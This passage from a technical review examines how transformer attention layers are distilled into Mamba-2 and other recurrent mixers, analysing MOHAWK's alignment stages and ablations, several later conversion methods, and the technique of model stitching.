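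Bick and colleagues also changed Mamba-2 to make it more like attention. A standard Mamba-2 layer shares $B$ and $C$, its keys and queries, among its heads. They gave each head its own $B$ and $C$ so that it could copy one attention head. They removed a nonlinear function and a normalisation step that have no counterpart in the teacher's attention layers. They kept Mamba-2's short convolution, which blends neighbouring tokens, and its gate, which rescales the output, but set both to have no effect at the start of training. The student's layers then differed from the teacher's only in how they computed the mixing matrix. The removed parts help Mamba-2 when it trains from scratch, but this student did not need them.

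### Three losses

The name MOHAWK stands for matrix orientation, hidden-state alignment, and weight transfer with knowledge distillation. The matrix stage trains each student mixer to reproduce the teacher's mixing matrix. If $M_l$ is the teacher's matrix in block $l$, $\hat M_l$ the student's, and $h_{l-1}$ the teacher's hidden states before that block, the loss for each head is

$$\|\hat M_l(h_{l-1})-M_l(h_{l-1})\|_F.$$

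This is layerwise teacher forcing, since both mixers receive the teacher's hidden states. The loss does not include the value vectors, so it trains only $B$, $C$ and the forgetting factors, which determine the weights. The stage takes a lot of compute and memory because it must write out a matrix that Mamba-2 normally never computes. For a text of 2,048 tokens, that matrix has about 4 million entries per head.

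The hidden-state stage compares the outputs of the two mixers, again on the teacher's hidden states. Write $a_l$ for the output of the teacher's attention layer, $\hat a_l$ for that of the student's Mamba layer, and $m_l$ for that of the MLP. If the student has a copy of the teacher's MLP, the two blocks produce

$$h_{l-1}+a_l(h_{l-1})+m_l(h_{l-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{l-1}+\hat a_l(h_{l-1})+m_l(h_{l-1}).$$

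The input and the MLP's output cancel in the difference, leaving $\hat a_l(h_{l-1})-a_l(h_{l-1})$, so matching whole blocks is the same as matching mixers for this teacher. In a Llama model, the MLP's input includes the attention layer's output, so any error in the mixer would also change the MLP's output.

In *Phi-Mamba*, the code released with the study, Bick, Li and colleagues average the length of this error over tokens without squaring it. Under a squared loss, a token with an error of 10 would produce a gradient on the student's output ten times as large as a token with an error of 1. Without the square, the two gradients are the same size. Training therefore does relatively less to correct the rare tokens on which the mixer fails badly, such as those for which the teacher looks up a name from earlier in the text.

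The output stage copies the teacher's embeddings, MLPs, normalisation layers and output matrix into the student, then trains the whole student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant and so has the same gradient. This is the first stage in which each block receives the student's own hidden states. The loss sometimes spiked, and Bick and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for the final model. They suspect that large updates did damage because the mixers were already close to the teacher's but the blocks did not yet work well together.

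The final model was trained on C4, a large collection of web text, with 80 million tokens for the matrix stage, 160 million for the hidden-state stage and 2.76 billion for the output stage. The two alignment stages together used only 8% of the tokens. The researchers stopped the hidden-state stage at 160 million because further training seemed to yield little improvement in the hidden-state distance or the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

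The MOHAWK experiments tested the models on six benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it picks which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. These five are multiple choice. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of passages in which the last sentence alone is not enough to predict it. None of these benchmarks requires the model to write a longer text, where its mistakes could build up.

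Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6%, against 64.9% for its teacher, Phi-1.5, and 59.6% for a Mamba-2 model of similar size trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens. Phi-Mamba also shared its teacher's strengths and weaknesses. On WinoGrande, Phi-1.5 scored 73.4, Phi-Mamba 71.7 and the from-scratch model 60.9. On LAMBADA, the from-scratch model scored 65.7, Phi-1.5 53.4 and Phi-Mamba 50.1.

### What each stage adds

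To compare the stages, Bick and colleagues gave every run 5 billion tokens in total, however many stages it included. They also trained two other students. One was a hybrid that kept four of the teacher's attention layers. The other was a control, a second Phi-1.5 with all the teacher's weights except those of the attention layers, which started from random values. Because the control had the teacher's architecture, it could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly, so any shortfall must come from training.

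| Stages | Phi-Mamba | Hybrid with 4 attention layers | Phi-1.5 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Output only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Hidden-state, then output | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

With the output stage alone, the control ended 5.0 points below the teacher, although it could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. Output distillation evidently has trouble rebuilding 24 attention layers from random weights in 5 billion tokens. About half of Phi-Mamba's 10.4-point shortfall under the same training may therefore not be due to its state space architecture. With all three stages, the control matched the teacher's average, and Phi-Mamba came within 2.2 points of it.

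Putting the hidden-state stage before the output stage raised the score by 7.8 points for Phi-Mamba, 4.4 for the control and 2.8 for the hybrid. Bick and colleagues conclude that this stage helps most when the student differs most from its teacher. That fits the results for the two Mamba students but not the control, which has the teacher's architecture and still gained more than the hybrid. The hybrid may have gained least because four of its mixers worked from the start. Earlier research on compressing transformers found that combining attention matching with hidden-state matching did not help and could hurt. Bick and colleagues point out that their method trains each block separately, whereas hidden-state losses in compression usually train the whole student at once.

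The matrix stage added much less, with average gains of 0.4 points for Phi-Mamba, 0.8 for the hybrid and 0.6 for the control. All three are positive, but each comes from single runs without error bars. In the checklist attached to the conference paper, Bick and colleagues justify the missing error bars by saying that the experiments were expensive and that language-modelling results are known to be reproducible across runs. For Phi-Mamba, however, adding the matrix stage raised ARC-Challenge by 2.7 points and lowered ARC-Easy by 2.3, so an average gain of 0.4 could easily be chance.

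### Science questions survive, context does not

Phi-Mamba had almost the same average score whether it was trained with the hidden-state stage alone or the output stage alone, but the two resulting students did well on different tasks.

| Model | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (teacher) | 73.4 | 75.6 | 48.0 | 76.6 | 62.6 | 53.4 |
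| Hidden-state only | 55.9 | 75.4 | 38.0 | 75.2 | 56.6 | 18.9 |
| Output only | 62.8 | 64.3 | 27.8 | 75.6 | 52.6 | 43.8 |
| Hidden-state, then output | 72.3 | 75.0 | 40.8 | 75.2 | 59.7 | 50.6 |
| All three | 74.8 | 72.7 | 43.5 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 49.2 |

After the hidden-state stage alone, the student almost matched its teacher on ARC-Easy but scored only about a third as high on LAMBADA. Part of this difference could come from the scoring. ARC-Easy is multiple choice, so the right answer only has to be more likely than a few others, while on LAMBADA the right word has to be the most likely in the whole vocabulary. But the student also did poorly on WinoGrande, which has only two choices, scoring 5.9 points above chance compared with the teacher's 23.4. LAMBADA and WinoGrande both depend on connecting a word with something specific earlier in the text, which is what the sequence mixer does.

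The control shows that layerwise training does not have to cause this failure. After the same stage and number of tokens, the control scored 51.3 on LAMBADA and the hybrid scored 36.1. Students with more attention layers lost less. The Mamba-2 layers were evidently worse at reproducing the teacher's outputs where context mattered, and their errors could build up over 24 blocks.

Output distillation brought the LAMBADA score back to 50.6. The student's architecture could therefore support whatever was missing after hidden-state matching, at least on passages this short. The score doesn't show whether the student now finds the missing word the way its teacher does, because training the whole model lets any layer make up for a lookup that another layer fails to perform.

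Output distillation alone did worst on science questions, leaving the student less than 3 points above guessing on ARC-Challenge. This may be because MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge, a hypothesis that Bick and colleagues cite as their reason for copying them. If randomly initialised mixers feed the copied MLPs useless input, early training may change the MLPs to suit that input and overwrite some of that knowledge. Mixers that already match the teacher's would avoid this.

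### Does a smaller distance make a better student?

Bick and colleagues argue that a smaller hidden-state distance leads to a better student. They first varied the distance by stopping the hidden-state stage after different numbers of tokens, from 10 million upwards, and then training each student with output distillation. In general, students that started this final stage closer to the teacher ended with lower perplexity. Given enough training, almost all of them beat a student trained by output distillation alone on the same total budget. However, students with lower perplexity did not always have higher benchmark accuracy. Longer training also changes other things about a student besides its average distance from the teacher.

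A comparison of three kinds of mixer, Toeplitz, low-rank and Mamba-2, supports the claim more directly. In a Toeplitz mixer, the weight one token gives another depends only on the distance between them, although in this version the weights could change from text to text. A low-rank mixer is linear attention without the normaliser. Each student trained on 1 billion tokens of hidden-state matching and 1 billion of output distillation, without the matrix stage. Accuracy here is the average over the five multiple-choice benchmarks.

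| Mixer | Distance between block outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz | 9.6 | 35.0 |
| Low-rank | 7.6 | 36.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 5.5 | 59.2 |

The students rank in the predicted order, but random guessing would score 35.0. Two of the three students had learned almost nothing that these benchmarks measure, so the experiment compares one successful student with two failed ones. Reducing the distance from 9.6 to 7.6 raised the score by 1.4 points, while reducing it from 7.6 to 5.5 raised it by 22.8, so if distance does determine quality, the relation is far from proportional.

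goombalab's *Cross-Architecture Distillation Part I*, the research group's blog post about the method, argues that a student can only be as good as its mixer is expressive. To measure expressiveness separately, Bick and colleagues took 1,000 texts of 512 tokens from each of several datasets, ran them through Llama-2-7B-Chat and recorded the mixing matrix of one random attention head per layer. They then looked for the closest matrix of each kind. The table gives the average Frobenius distance on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for two sizes $N$ of the recurrent state. A Toeplitz matrix has no such state.

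| Kind of matrix | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Low-rank | 0.619 | 0.132 |
| Low-rank with a fixed rate of forgetting | 0.530 | 0.110 |
| Low-rank with a variable rate of forgetting | 0.522 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus an extra weight on each token itself (Mamba-2) | 0.477 | 0.097 |
| General state space model | 0.266 | 0.046 |

A matrix of zeros is also a Toeplitz matrix, so the attention matrices must have had an average norm of at least 12.0. Mamba-2's average error of 0.097 is less than 1% of that. Real attention heads on short texts are evidently much easier to approximate than the worst case from the previous section, in which every token attends to a different earlier one. Forgetting at a constant rate gave most of the benefit. Letting the rate vary from token to token, which distinguishes Mamba-2 from simpler designs, reduced the error only from 0.110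 to 0.107.

This test measures only what a mixer could represent, because Bick and colleagues fitted the Mamba-2 matrices separately for each text, using 10,000 steps of gradient descent. A trained layer must compute a suitable matrix for any text from one set of weights. The errors also predict accuracy poorly. With $N=64$, the low-rank error is about a ninetieth of the Toeplitz error, yet both students scored near chance. Mamba-2's error is only about a quarter smaller than the low-rank error, but its student scored 22.8 points higher than the low-rank student.

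Hybrid students are evidence against the claim. Bick and colleagues kept four attention layers in five arrangements and trained each hybrid with all three stages. They measured the average distance between block outputs at the start of the experiment.

| Attention layers kept | Initial distance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10.4 | 62.6 |
| 1, 7, 13, 19 | 9.8 | 62.8 |
| 3, 9, 15, 21 | 9.6 | 63.4 |
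| 5, 12, 17, 23 | 9.6 | 64.0 |
| 21–24 | 8.6 | 62.2 |

In the first four rows, accuracy rises as distance falls, but the last arrangement has the smallest distance and the lowest score. The paper lists the distance for the arrangement with layers 5, 12, 17 and 23 as 9.6 in one table and 8.6 in another. If 8.6 is correct, the best and worst hybrids started equally close to the teacher, which doesn't support the claim either.

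An average over blocks also doesn't depend on where the errors occur. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so replacing late layers probably causes the largest absolute errors, and keeping those layers lowers the average most. But an error in an early block passes through more of the network, which the error bound in the previous section takes into account. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) keeps the attention layers whose replacement harms recall most, instead of choosing layers by distance.

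The hybrids differ by less than two points, which may not be enough to support either side. In a related experiment, students with one and two attention layers scored 61.8 and 62.3, below the 62.7 of Phi-Mamba, which has none. Bick and colleagues think hybrids may need different training settings, but differences of about a point may also be due to chance. Distances are also hard to compare between experiments. A Toeplitz student at a distance of 9.6 scored no better than random guessing, while a hybrid that started at the same distance reached a score of 64.0.

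### Mixing matrices drift apart and return

During the hidden-state stage, Bick and colleagues kept measuring the distance between the student's and teacher's mixing matrices, although the loss no longer included it. This distance first grew and later shrank, while the block outputs kept improving. Students that had gone through the matrix stage reached a smaller hidden-state distance than those that had skipped it.

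The initial drift shows that the mismatch between the weights $(0.25, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.75, 0, 0)$ in the three-token example can also arise in training, since a layer's output moved closer to the teacher's while its mixing weights became less similar. The later return is evidence that matching hidden states does put some pressure on the computation behind them, though indirectly and slowly. Over millions of tokens, few sets of weights give the right output for every text, and the teacher's own weights are among them.

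These measurements cover only the first two stages. The output stage used more than ten times as many tokens as the other two combined, and its loss doesn't measure how closely the student's mixing matrices or hidden states match the teacher's. The matrices could have drifted again during that stage, so a close match after the hidden-state stage is not evidence that the finished student's matrices still match.

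### The copied weights

Phi-Mamba was trained on 3 billion tokens, but its embeddings, MLPs and output matrix came from a model trained on 150 billion. Comparing it with Mamba models trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence of how much a student can learn from an alignment penalty. The comparison between stages is less affected, because the run with only the output stage had the same copied weights and still scored 54.5 against 62.3. Even the student with only the hidden-state stage must have used the teacher's embeddings and output matrix, since that stage trains neither.

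Hidden-state matching may still help only because the student has copied weights. Matching makes the student's states fit layers trained to use the teacher's coordinates, and a student without such layers might gain nothing from it. Bick and colleagues did not train a student without copied weights. In *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started all their students from random weights and got much worse results with MOHAWK. A student of about Phi-Mamba's size, trained with the matrix and output stages on 3 billion tokens of C4, scored 36.2 on ARC-Easy, while Phi-Mamba had scored 64.3 with copied weights and output distillation alone.

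In a smaller test, with a teacher of 88 million parameters, Wang and colleagues also added the hidden-state stage. The student's perplexity rose from 58.4 to 73.7 when the alignment budget stayed the same, and to 75.6 when the new stage got extra tokens. They suggest that the additional matching imposed conflicting constraints. This fits the idea that matched states help mainly when the layers that receive them come from the teacher. But Wang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their reimplementation used a different learning rate. It also used so little training that even the best student in the comparison had nearly twice the teacher's perplexity of 28.2. When they doubled the output distillation, the student trained with their own method reached 30.1.

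Bick and colleagues ran MOHAWK with everything except the Mamba-2 layers frozen, which cut the number of trained parameters by more than half. The average benchmark score fell from 62.7 to 61.4, mostly because of a 5.7-point drop on WinoGrande, while the hybrid's average fell from 64.0 to 63.9. These small losses mean that training the new mixers alone can account for nearly all of the recovery, without adapting the MLPs.

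The frozen run is also the study's best evidence about the student's hidden states. The rotated student from the measurement section would have failed completely with frozen MLPs. The student in this run kept most of the teacher's abilities, so the new mixers in every block must have produced states that the teacher's MLPs could use.

That still leaves the mixers some freedom in how they divide the work. Suppose the teacher's attention layer in block 8 fetches a name from earlier in the text, and the student's mixer fetches it in block 9 instead. Because attention and MLP run in parallel within each block of this model, the name first reaches an MLP in block 9 of the teacher and block 10 of the student. If the MLP in block 9 doesn't use the name, the two models can still give the same answer.

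## Changing what is aligned and on which inputs

MOHAWK matches mixing matrices first and mixer outputs second, counts every token equally, and feeds each student block the teacher's hidden states. Later conversion studies have changed these choices. These studies differ in their teachers, sequence mixers, data and tests, and in whether their students keep any attention layers, so ranking their final scores would mean little. The useful comparisons are within a study, between students that differ only in the alignment step.

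### Keys and queries as the target

MOHAWK's matrix stage has to write out a weight for every pair of tokens. Wang and colleagues, who reran MOHAWK on students with random starting weights, proposed a cheaper target in the same study. Since Mamba's $B_t$ acts as a key and its $C_t$ as a query, their method, CAB (the attention bridge), matches these vectors one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\Big(\|K_{g(l)}-\phi_B(B_l)\|^2+\|Q_{g(l)}-\phi_C(C_l)\|^2\Big).$$

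Here $n$ is the number of student layers, and $g(l)$ is the teacher layer at the same relative depth as student layer $l$. The bridge consists of $\phi_B$ and $\phi_C$, two small MLPs that map the student's vectors into the teacher's coordinates. On texts of 1,024 tokens, CAB used a tenth of the memory of full-matrix matching and ran four times as fast.

Inserting a transformer's attention into Mamba without a bridge made performance collapse. A likely reason is that mixing weights are useful only with value vectors and later layers that suit them, and a Mamba model with its own parameters has neither.

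The bridge also makes the match looser, because the student computes its mixing weights from $C_i^\top B_j$, not from the bridged vectors. Those weights can differ from the teacher's even if the bridge reproduces the teacher's keys and queries exactly. They did move closer in an image model trained with CAB, where the similarity between its mixing matrices and those of a trained vision transformer rose sharply after the third layer, though it fell slightly before that.

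The main test used DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 5 million parameters, as the teacher and Vim-Tiny, a Mamba image model with 7 million, as the student. Training ran for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on a tenth of ImageNet.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 32.9 |
| Output distillation | 42.0 |
| Copied attention projections, then distillation | 41.5 |
| Matched mixing matrices, then distillation | 45.1 |
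| CAB | 49.2 |

Aligning only $B$ gave 48.7% and aligning only $C$ gave 48.8%, so either one brought most of the gain. The starting value of the forgetting factors mattered far more. CAB starts them near 1, so that the student forgets almost nothing. With Mamba's usual starting values, the same alignment reached only 43.1%, barely better than output distillation. No student in the ablation combines CAB's starting values with output distillation alone, so some of the gain credited to alignment may come from the starting values.

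The matrix-matching baseline is MOHAWK without its hidden-state stage, so the experiment compares two ways of matching attention weights. It does not test whether weights or outputs are the better target. The best evidence on that question is still MOHAWK's ablation, in which matching outputs helped far more than matching matrices.

More data removed most of CAB's advantage. On all of ImageNet, output distillation reached 74.56%, and using CAB for the first 50 epochs before switching to output distillation reached 74.85%. Using CAB for all 300 epochs reached 71.34%, below the teacher's 72.20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that prolonged matching over-constrains a student that cannot mix tokens exactly as attention does.

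### Linear attention as an intermediate student

A Mamba-2 layer whose state does not decay is linear attention without the normaliser. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to convert a transformer in two steps, first to linear attention and then to Mamba-2.

The first stage keeps the teacher's query, key and value projections and learns the function $\phi$ that replaces the exponential:

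$$\phi(x)=\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the output of each linear attention layer points in the same direction as the teacher's, as measured by cosine similarity. For the second stage, Moudgil and colleagues place the learned keys and queries in a Mamba-2 layer as $B$ and $C$, set every forgetting factor to 1, restore the normaliser, and make the gate and the short convolution do nothing. The Mamba student therefore begins with the same outputs as the linear attention model. Further training lets it use the parts that linear attention lacks.

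The teacher was Pythia-1B, an open transformer, and the experiments at this size used 10 billion tokens of web text. The student, which keeps no attention layers, reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86. (The first version of the study had a bug that kept the forgetting factors from training properly, and these figures come from the corrected experiments.)

The student's perplexity was only 1% above the teacher's, but the student still fell behind on tasks that depend on recalling something from the context. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and few of them need that kind of recall. Moudgil and colleagues decline to compare their numbers with MOHAWK's because the teacher and training data differ. Their student was also trained on more than three times as many tokens as Phi-Mamba.

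### Setting the memory before alignment

Forgetting nothing is a convenient start, but many attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, instead set each head's memory according to how the teacher's head behaves. Their students are hybrids that replace some attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mixer that updates its memory by

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top.$$

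The forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ works as in Mamba-2. The write strength $\beta_t$ controls how much the layer erases of the old value under the current key and how strongly it stores the new one.

Conversion methods usually copy the teacher's query, key and value projections. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang and colleagues found that copying them beat random initialisation on every benchmark they tried. But a transformer has no forgetting factors or write strengths to copy. Zhou and colleagues estimate them from the teacher's attention weights on a small set of texts. If a head looks back $d$ tokens on average, its memory should fade by half over $d$ tokens, which gives

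$$\alpha=2^{-1/d}.$$

A head that attends 10 tokens back starts with a factor of 0.933, and one that attends 1,000 tokens back starts with 0.9993. Write strength ranges from 0.3 for heads that spread their attention evenly to 0.7 for heads that concentrate on a few tokens. The method also rescales the values to fit the size of the teacher's output and nearly closes the output gate, so a badly adjusted layer does little harm. A brief alignment step then trains each new layer to match the teacher's mixer output, using a squared L2 loss.

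Before any distillation, five versions of a student of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, had these perplexities:

| Starting point | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Copied projections only | 37,337 |
| Copied projections, output gates at zero | 22,469 |
| Calibration only | 22,471 |
| Alignment only | 2,016 |
| Calibration, then alignment | 424 |

Calibration alone was no better than closing the gates, as expected, since nearly closed gates let through little of what the memory contains. It helped only after alignment, which reached a perplexity almost five times lower when it started from the calibrated student. All five students were still useless as language models at this point, with average benchmark scores between 30.7 and 32.1.

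After more training, the full method's advantage over copied projections depended on the teacher. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and evenly spaced attention layers, the full method averaged 62.6 over twelve benchmarks after 100 million tokens, while copied projections averaged 37.2. After 700 million tokens, the full method reached 64.4, close to the teacher's 64.8, and copied projections reached 61.4. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full method led by only 0.3 points at 100 million tokens and 0.2 at 700 million.

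In selected runs, the method reached the same quality with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens, counting only the output distillation stage. Both groups of students also went through a standard hidden-state stage, so the calibrated students had received two rounds of alignment, and the savings are not due to calibration alone.

### Weighting positions by what they contain

A uniform L2 penalty weights squared errors equally at all positions, even though most positions in an image show very little. In *HEED*, Liang and Jha (2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, by replacing three quarters of its attention layers with Mamba-2. After output distillation, the student stayed within about 2 points of its teacher on tests of visual reasoning but lost 13 points on tests of reading text in images and documents, where it could recognise a receipt but misread its digits.

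Suppose an image consists of 1,000 patches, the small squares that serve as tokens, and that 50 contain text while 950 show a blank background. A student with limited memory could reduce the squared error by 0.01 on every background patch in exchange for an increase of 0.1 on every text patch. If all patches count equally, the total loss falls by 9.5 from the background and rises by 5 from the text, so training encourages this change even though it makes the text harder to read. If each text patch counts 7.4 times as much as a background patch, the increase from the text becomes 37, so the change raises the total loss and training discourages it.

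To find the patches that matter, Liang and Jha compare each patch $p$ with its neighbours in a three-by-three window, $\mathcal N(p)$. With $v_p$ as the patch's feature vector from the frozen image encoder, its density and its weight in the loss are

$$\rho(p)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(p)|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)}\cos(v_p,v_q),\qquad w(p)\propto e^{\tilde\rho(p)/0.5},$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the density rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image. A patch of sky resembles its neighbours and gets a low weight, while a printed digit gets a high one. The densest patch counts $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as the least dense.

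In the student trained by output distillation, the densest tenth of positions lay 3.6 times as far from the teacher's hidden states as the least dense tenth. Hiding the densest tenth from the teacher changed its answer score 3.5 times as much as hiding the least dense tenth. On patches without text, these ratios fell to 2.9 and 2.2. Density also predicted the student's drift better than did the layer's depth, the teacher's attention, or whether the token was visual or textual. This student was trained without any alignment penalty, so the measurements show where conversion does damage but not what a uniform penalty would miss.

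In a direct comparison, Liang and Jha kept the architecture, data and training budget fixed and changed only the alignment stages. These stages match the residual stream after each replaced layer and use 40% of the tokens.

| Change in the alignment stages | Gain in text reading (OCRBench v2) | Gain in average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From no alignment to uniform alignment | 4.0 | 2.9 |
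| From uniform to density-weighted alignment | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8.7 | 5.1 |

Weighting the same number of positions at random worked less well, so the gain depended on which positions got the extra weight. However, the method gives all text tokens in the input the same density, so it can't identify which words in a document matter most. MOHAWK's code does nearly the opposite for text, because its unsquared loss reduces the influence of the tokens with the largest errors.

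### Errors that build up across layers

When each student block receives the student's own states, an early error reaches every later block. Yao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation for High-Resolution Image Generation*, expected this to be especially harmful in their setting. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many steps. In their teacher, PixArt-α, every patch can attend to every other, while a Mamba layer processes the patches in sequence. Their student replaces 24 of the teacher's 28 attention layers with Mamba-2 layers that scan the image in both directions.

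The first stage uses layerwise teacher forcing to match the student's mixer outputs to the teacher's. The next stage trains the assembled student on its own states, with a loss on its predictions and a smaller loss on mixer outputs. The parts were added one at a time and evaluated on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects, colours and positions requested in the prompt.

| Training, with each row adding to the one above | GenEval |
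|---|---|
| Hybrid student without a teacher | 0.301 |
| Teacher's weights outside the Mamba layers | 0.397 |
| Output distillation | 0.452 |
| Matching mixer outputs on the student's own states | 0.462 |
| Layerwise teacher forcing | 0.485 |
| *PixArt-α (teacher)* | *0.481* |

Teacher forcing added 0.023, more than twice the gain from matching on the student's own states. Most of the improvement came from prompts for two objects, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and from matching colours to the right objects. Counting fell from 0.47 to 0.44. Yao and colleagues conclude that teacher forcing helps Mamba layers learn relationships across the whole image. The order of the additions may matter, though, because the hidden-state loss came first and left less for teacher forcing to improve. The student's FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, remained worse than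 its teacher's, at 8.63 against 7.32.

*ET* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the inputs according to the task. It fits each layer's new parameters by least squares, without gradient descent. For image classifiers, every layer receives the teacher's states (teacher forcing). For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, it converts the layers in order and gives each one the states of the partly converted model, but the target is still the teacher's original output. Each layer can then correct errors from earlier layers, which teacher forcing does not allow.

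After fitting on 1,024 unlabelled images, a converted classifier reached 79.64% on ImageNet, compared with 79.83% for its teacher. The converted diffusion model had an FID of 5.61, compared with 2.27 for its teacher, and 250 small gradient updates then lowered it to 2.59. The two kinds of input were used with different models, so these results don't show which is better. The new layers also keep exact attention over nearby patches and a few shared ones, so they have less to approximate than a Mamba layer does.

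### Errors that build up across tokens

Another mismatch arises because the student reads text from a fixed collection during output distillation but reads its own previous words during use. A wrong word changes the recurrent state, which affects every later prediction. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* that converted students could do well on short multiple-choice tests yet fall into repetition or unrelated prose in long answers.

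Layerwise teacher forcing can't fix this, because it concerns the states that pass between layers, not the words that pass between steps. Raje and colleagues therefore keep a short hidden-state stage and output distillation, then add a stage in which the student writes its own answers. The teacher reads each answer and gives its probabilities for every next token, and training minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

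where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. The student thus learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. Answers start at 512 tokens, and the limit doubles, up to 32,000, each time progress stalls.

Qwen3-4B was converted into a hybrid with 27 Gated DeltaNet layers and 9 attention layers, and this last stage was then compared with ordinary distillation for the same number of tokens. The table gives each method's accuracy after 400 million training tokens, measured on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on two years of the harder AIME contest.

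| Source of the text in the last stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| Teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Student | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |

Text written by the teacher was hardly better than the fixed dataset, so the quality of the text doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain could come from the loss, which averages over the student's probabilities, while ordinary output distillation averages over the teacher's. After training on 2 billion tokens of its own text, the student averaged 67.6 on mathematics, against 81.1 for its teacher. A student of MiMo-7B, another open model, came closer to its teacher, at 72.2 against 77.3.

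In this stage, the loss depends only on the student's predictions. The hidden-state stage used 100 million of about 3 billion training tokens, so for the remaining 97% no penalty kept the student's hidden states close to the teacher's. The improvement in mathematics is therefore not evidence that the two models reason through the same internal steps.

### How much the hidden-state stage contributes

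Conversion now usually includes hidden-state alignment, though often as a small part. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to linear attention, using 350 to 700 million tokens. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000. Zhou and colleagues trained all their students with the two-stage RADLADS recipe, which aligns hidden states and then distills outputs.

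Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, follow the same order. Each layer of their student combines mLSTM, a recurrent mixer with learned forgetting, and softmax attention over the first four tokens and the last 512. The alignment stage trains only the new parameters to match the teacher's attention outputs, using 655 million tokens. Output distillation then trains the whole student, on 5 billion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 billion for Olmo3-7B. The Llama student fully recovered its teacher's performance on language understanding tests, and the Olmo student nearly did.

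Neither result shows how much alignment contributed. The main ablations by Hauzenberger and colleagues vary the mixer, the output loss and the number of weights trained, but every student goes through the alignment stage. Alignment could have contributed little to a good final score after training on billions of further tokens. The low cost of RADLADS likewise shows that the whole recipe is efficient, but not which stage makes it efficient.

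The controlled comparisons suggest that alignment mainly reduces the amount of training a student needs. It helped Phi-Mamba greatly when training was limited to 5 billion tokens, and it raised the score of Liang and Jha's student by 2.9 points on average. But CAB's advantage nearly disappeared with the full image dataset, and in the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment, the lead from a better start shrank from 25 points to 3 as training continued. None of these studies trained students with and without alignment until both stopped improving, which would show whether any difference remains.

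Close imitation can also hurt a student's performance. In the output stage, Hauzenberger and colleagues got the best results by weighting next-word prediction at 0.9 and the match to the teacher's probabilities at 0.1. Training on the match alone did worse, even on data from the teacher's own training. They attribute this to over-constraining the student, the same explanation Wang and colleagues gave for the harm from 300 epochs of CAB.

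## Stitching one network onto another

Stitching tests whether an aligned student's hidden states could replace the teacher's, which the student's benchmark scores don't show. It joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

### Two ways to fit the map

Take two trained networks, $A$ and $B$, and freeze both. Run an input $x$ through the first $i$ layers of $A$, the sender. Pass the resulting hidden states through a simple map $T$, and feed the result to the layers of $B$, the receiver, that come after its layer $j$:

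$$B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Only the map $T$, called the stitching layer, is trained. If the stitched network scores about as well as the receiver does alone, the sender's states contain the information the receiver's later layers use, in a form that $T$ can convert. The stitching penalty is any increase in error over the receiver alone.

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways to fit the map. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the receiver's own hidden states:

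$$\min_T\ \mathbb E_x\,\|T(A_{\le i}(x))-B_{\le j}(x)\|^2.$$

This is ordinary linear regression, so the best map follows from a formula. Task-loss matching instead fits the map by gradient descent, through the frozen layers of the receiver, to make the final output right:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathcal L\big(B_{>j}(T(A_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the task's loss and $y$ is either the correct answer or the receiver's own prediction.

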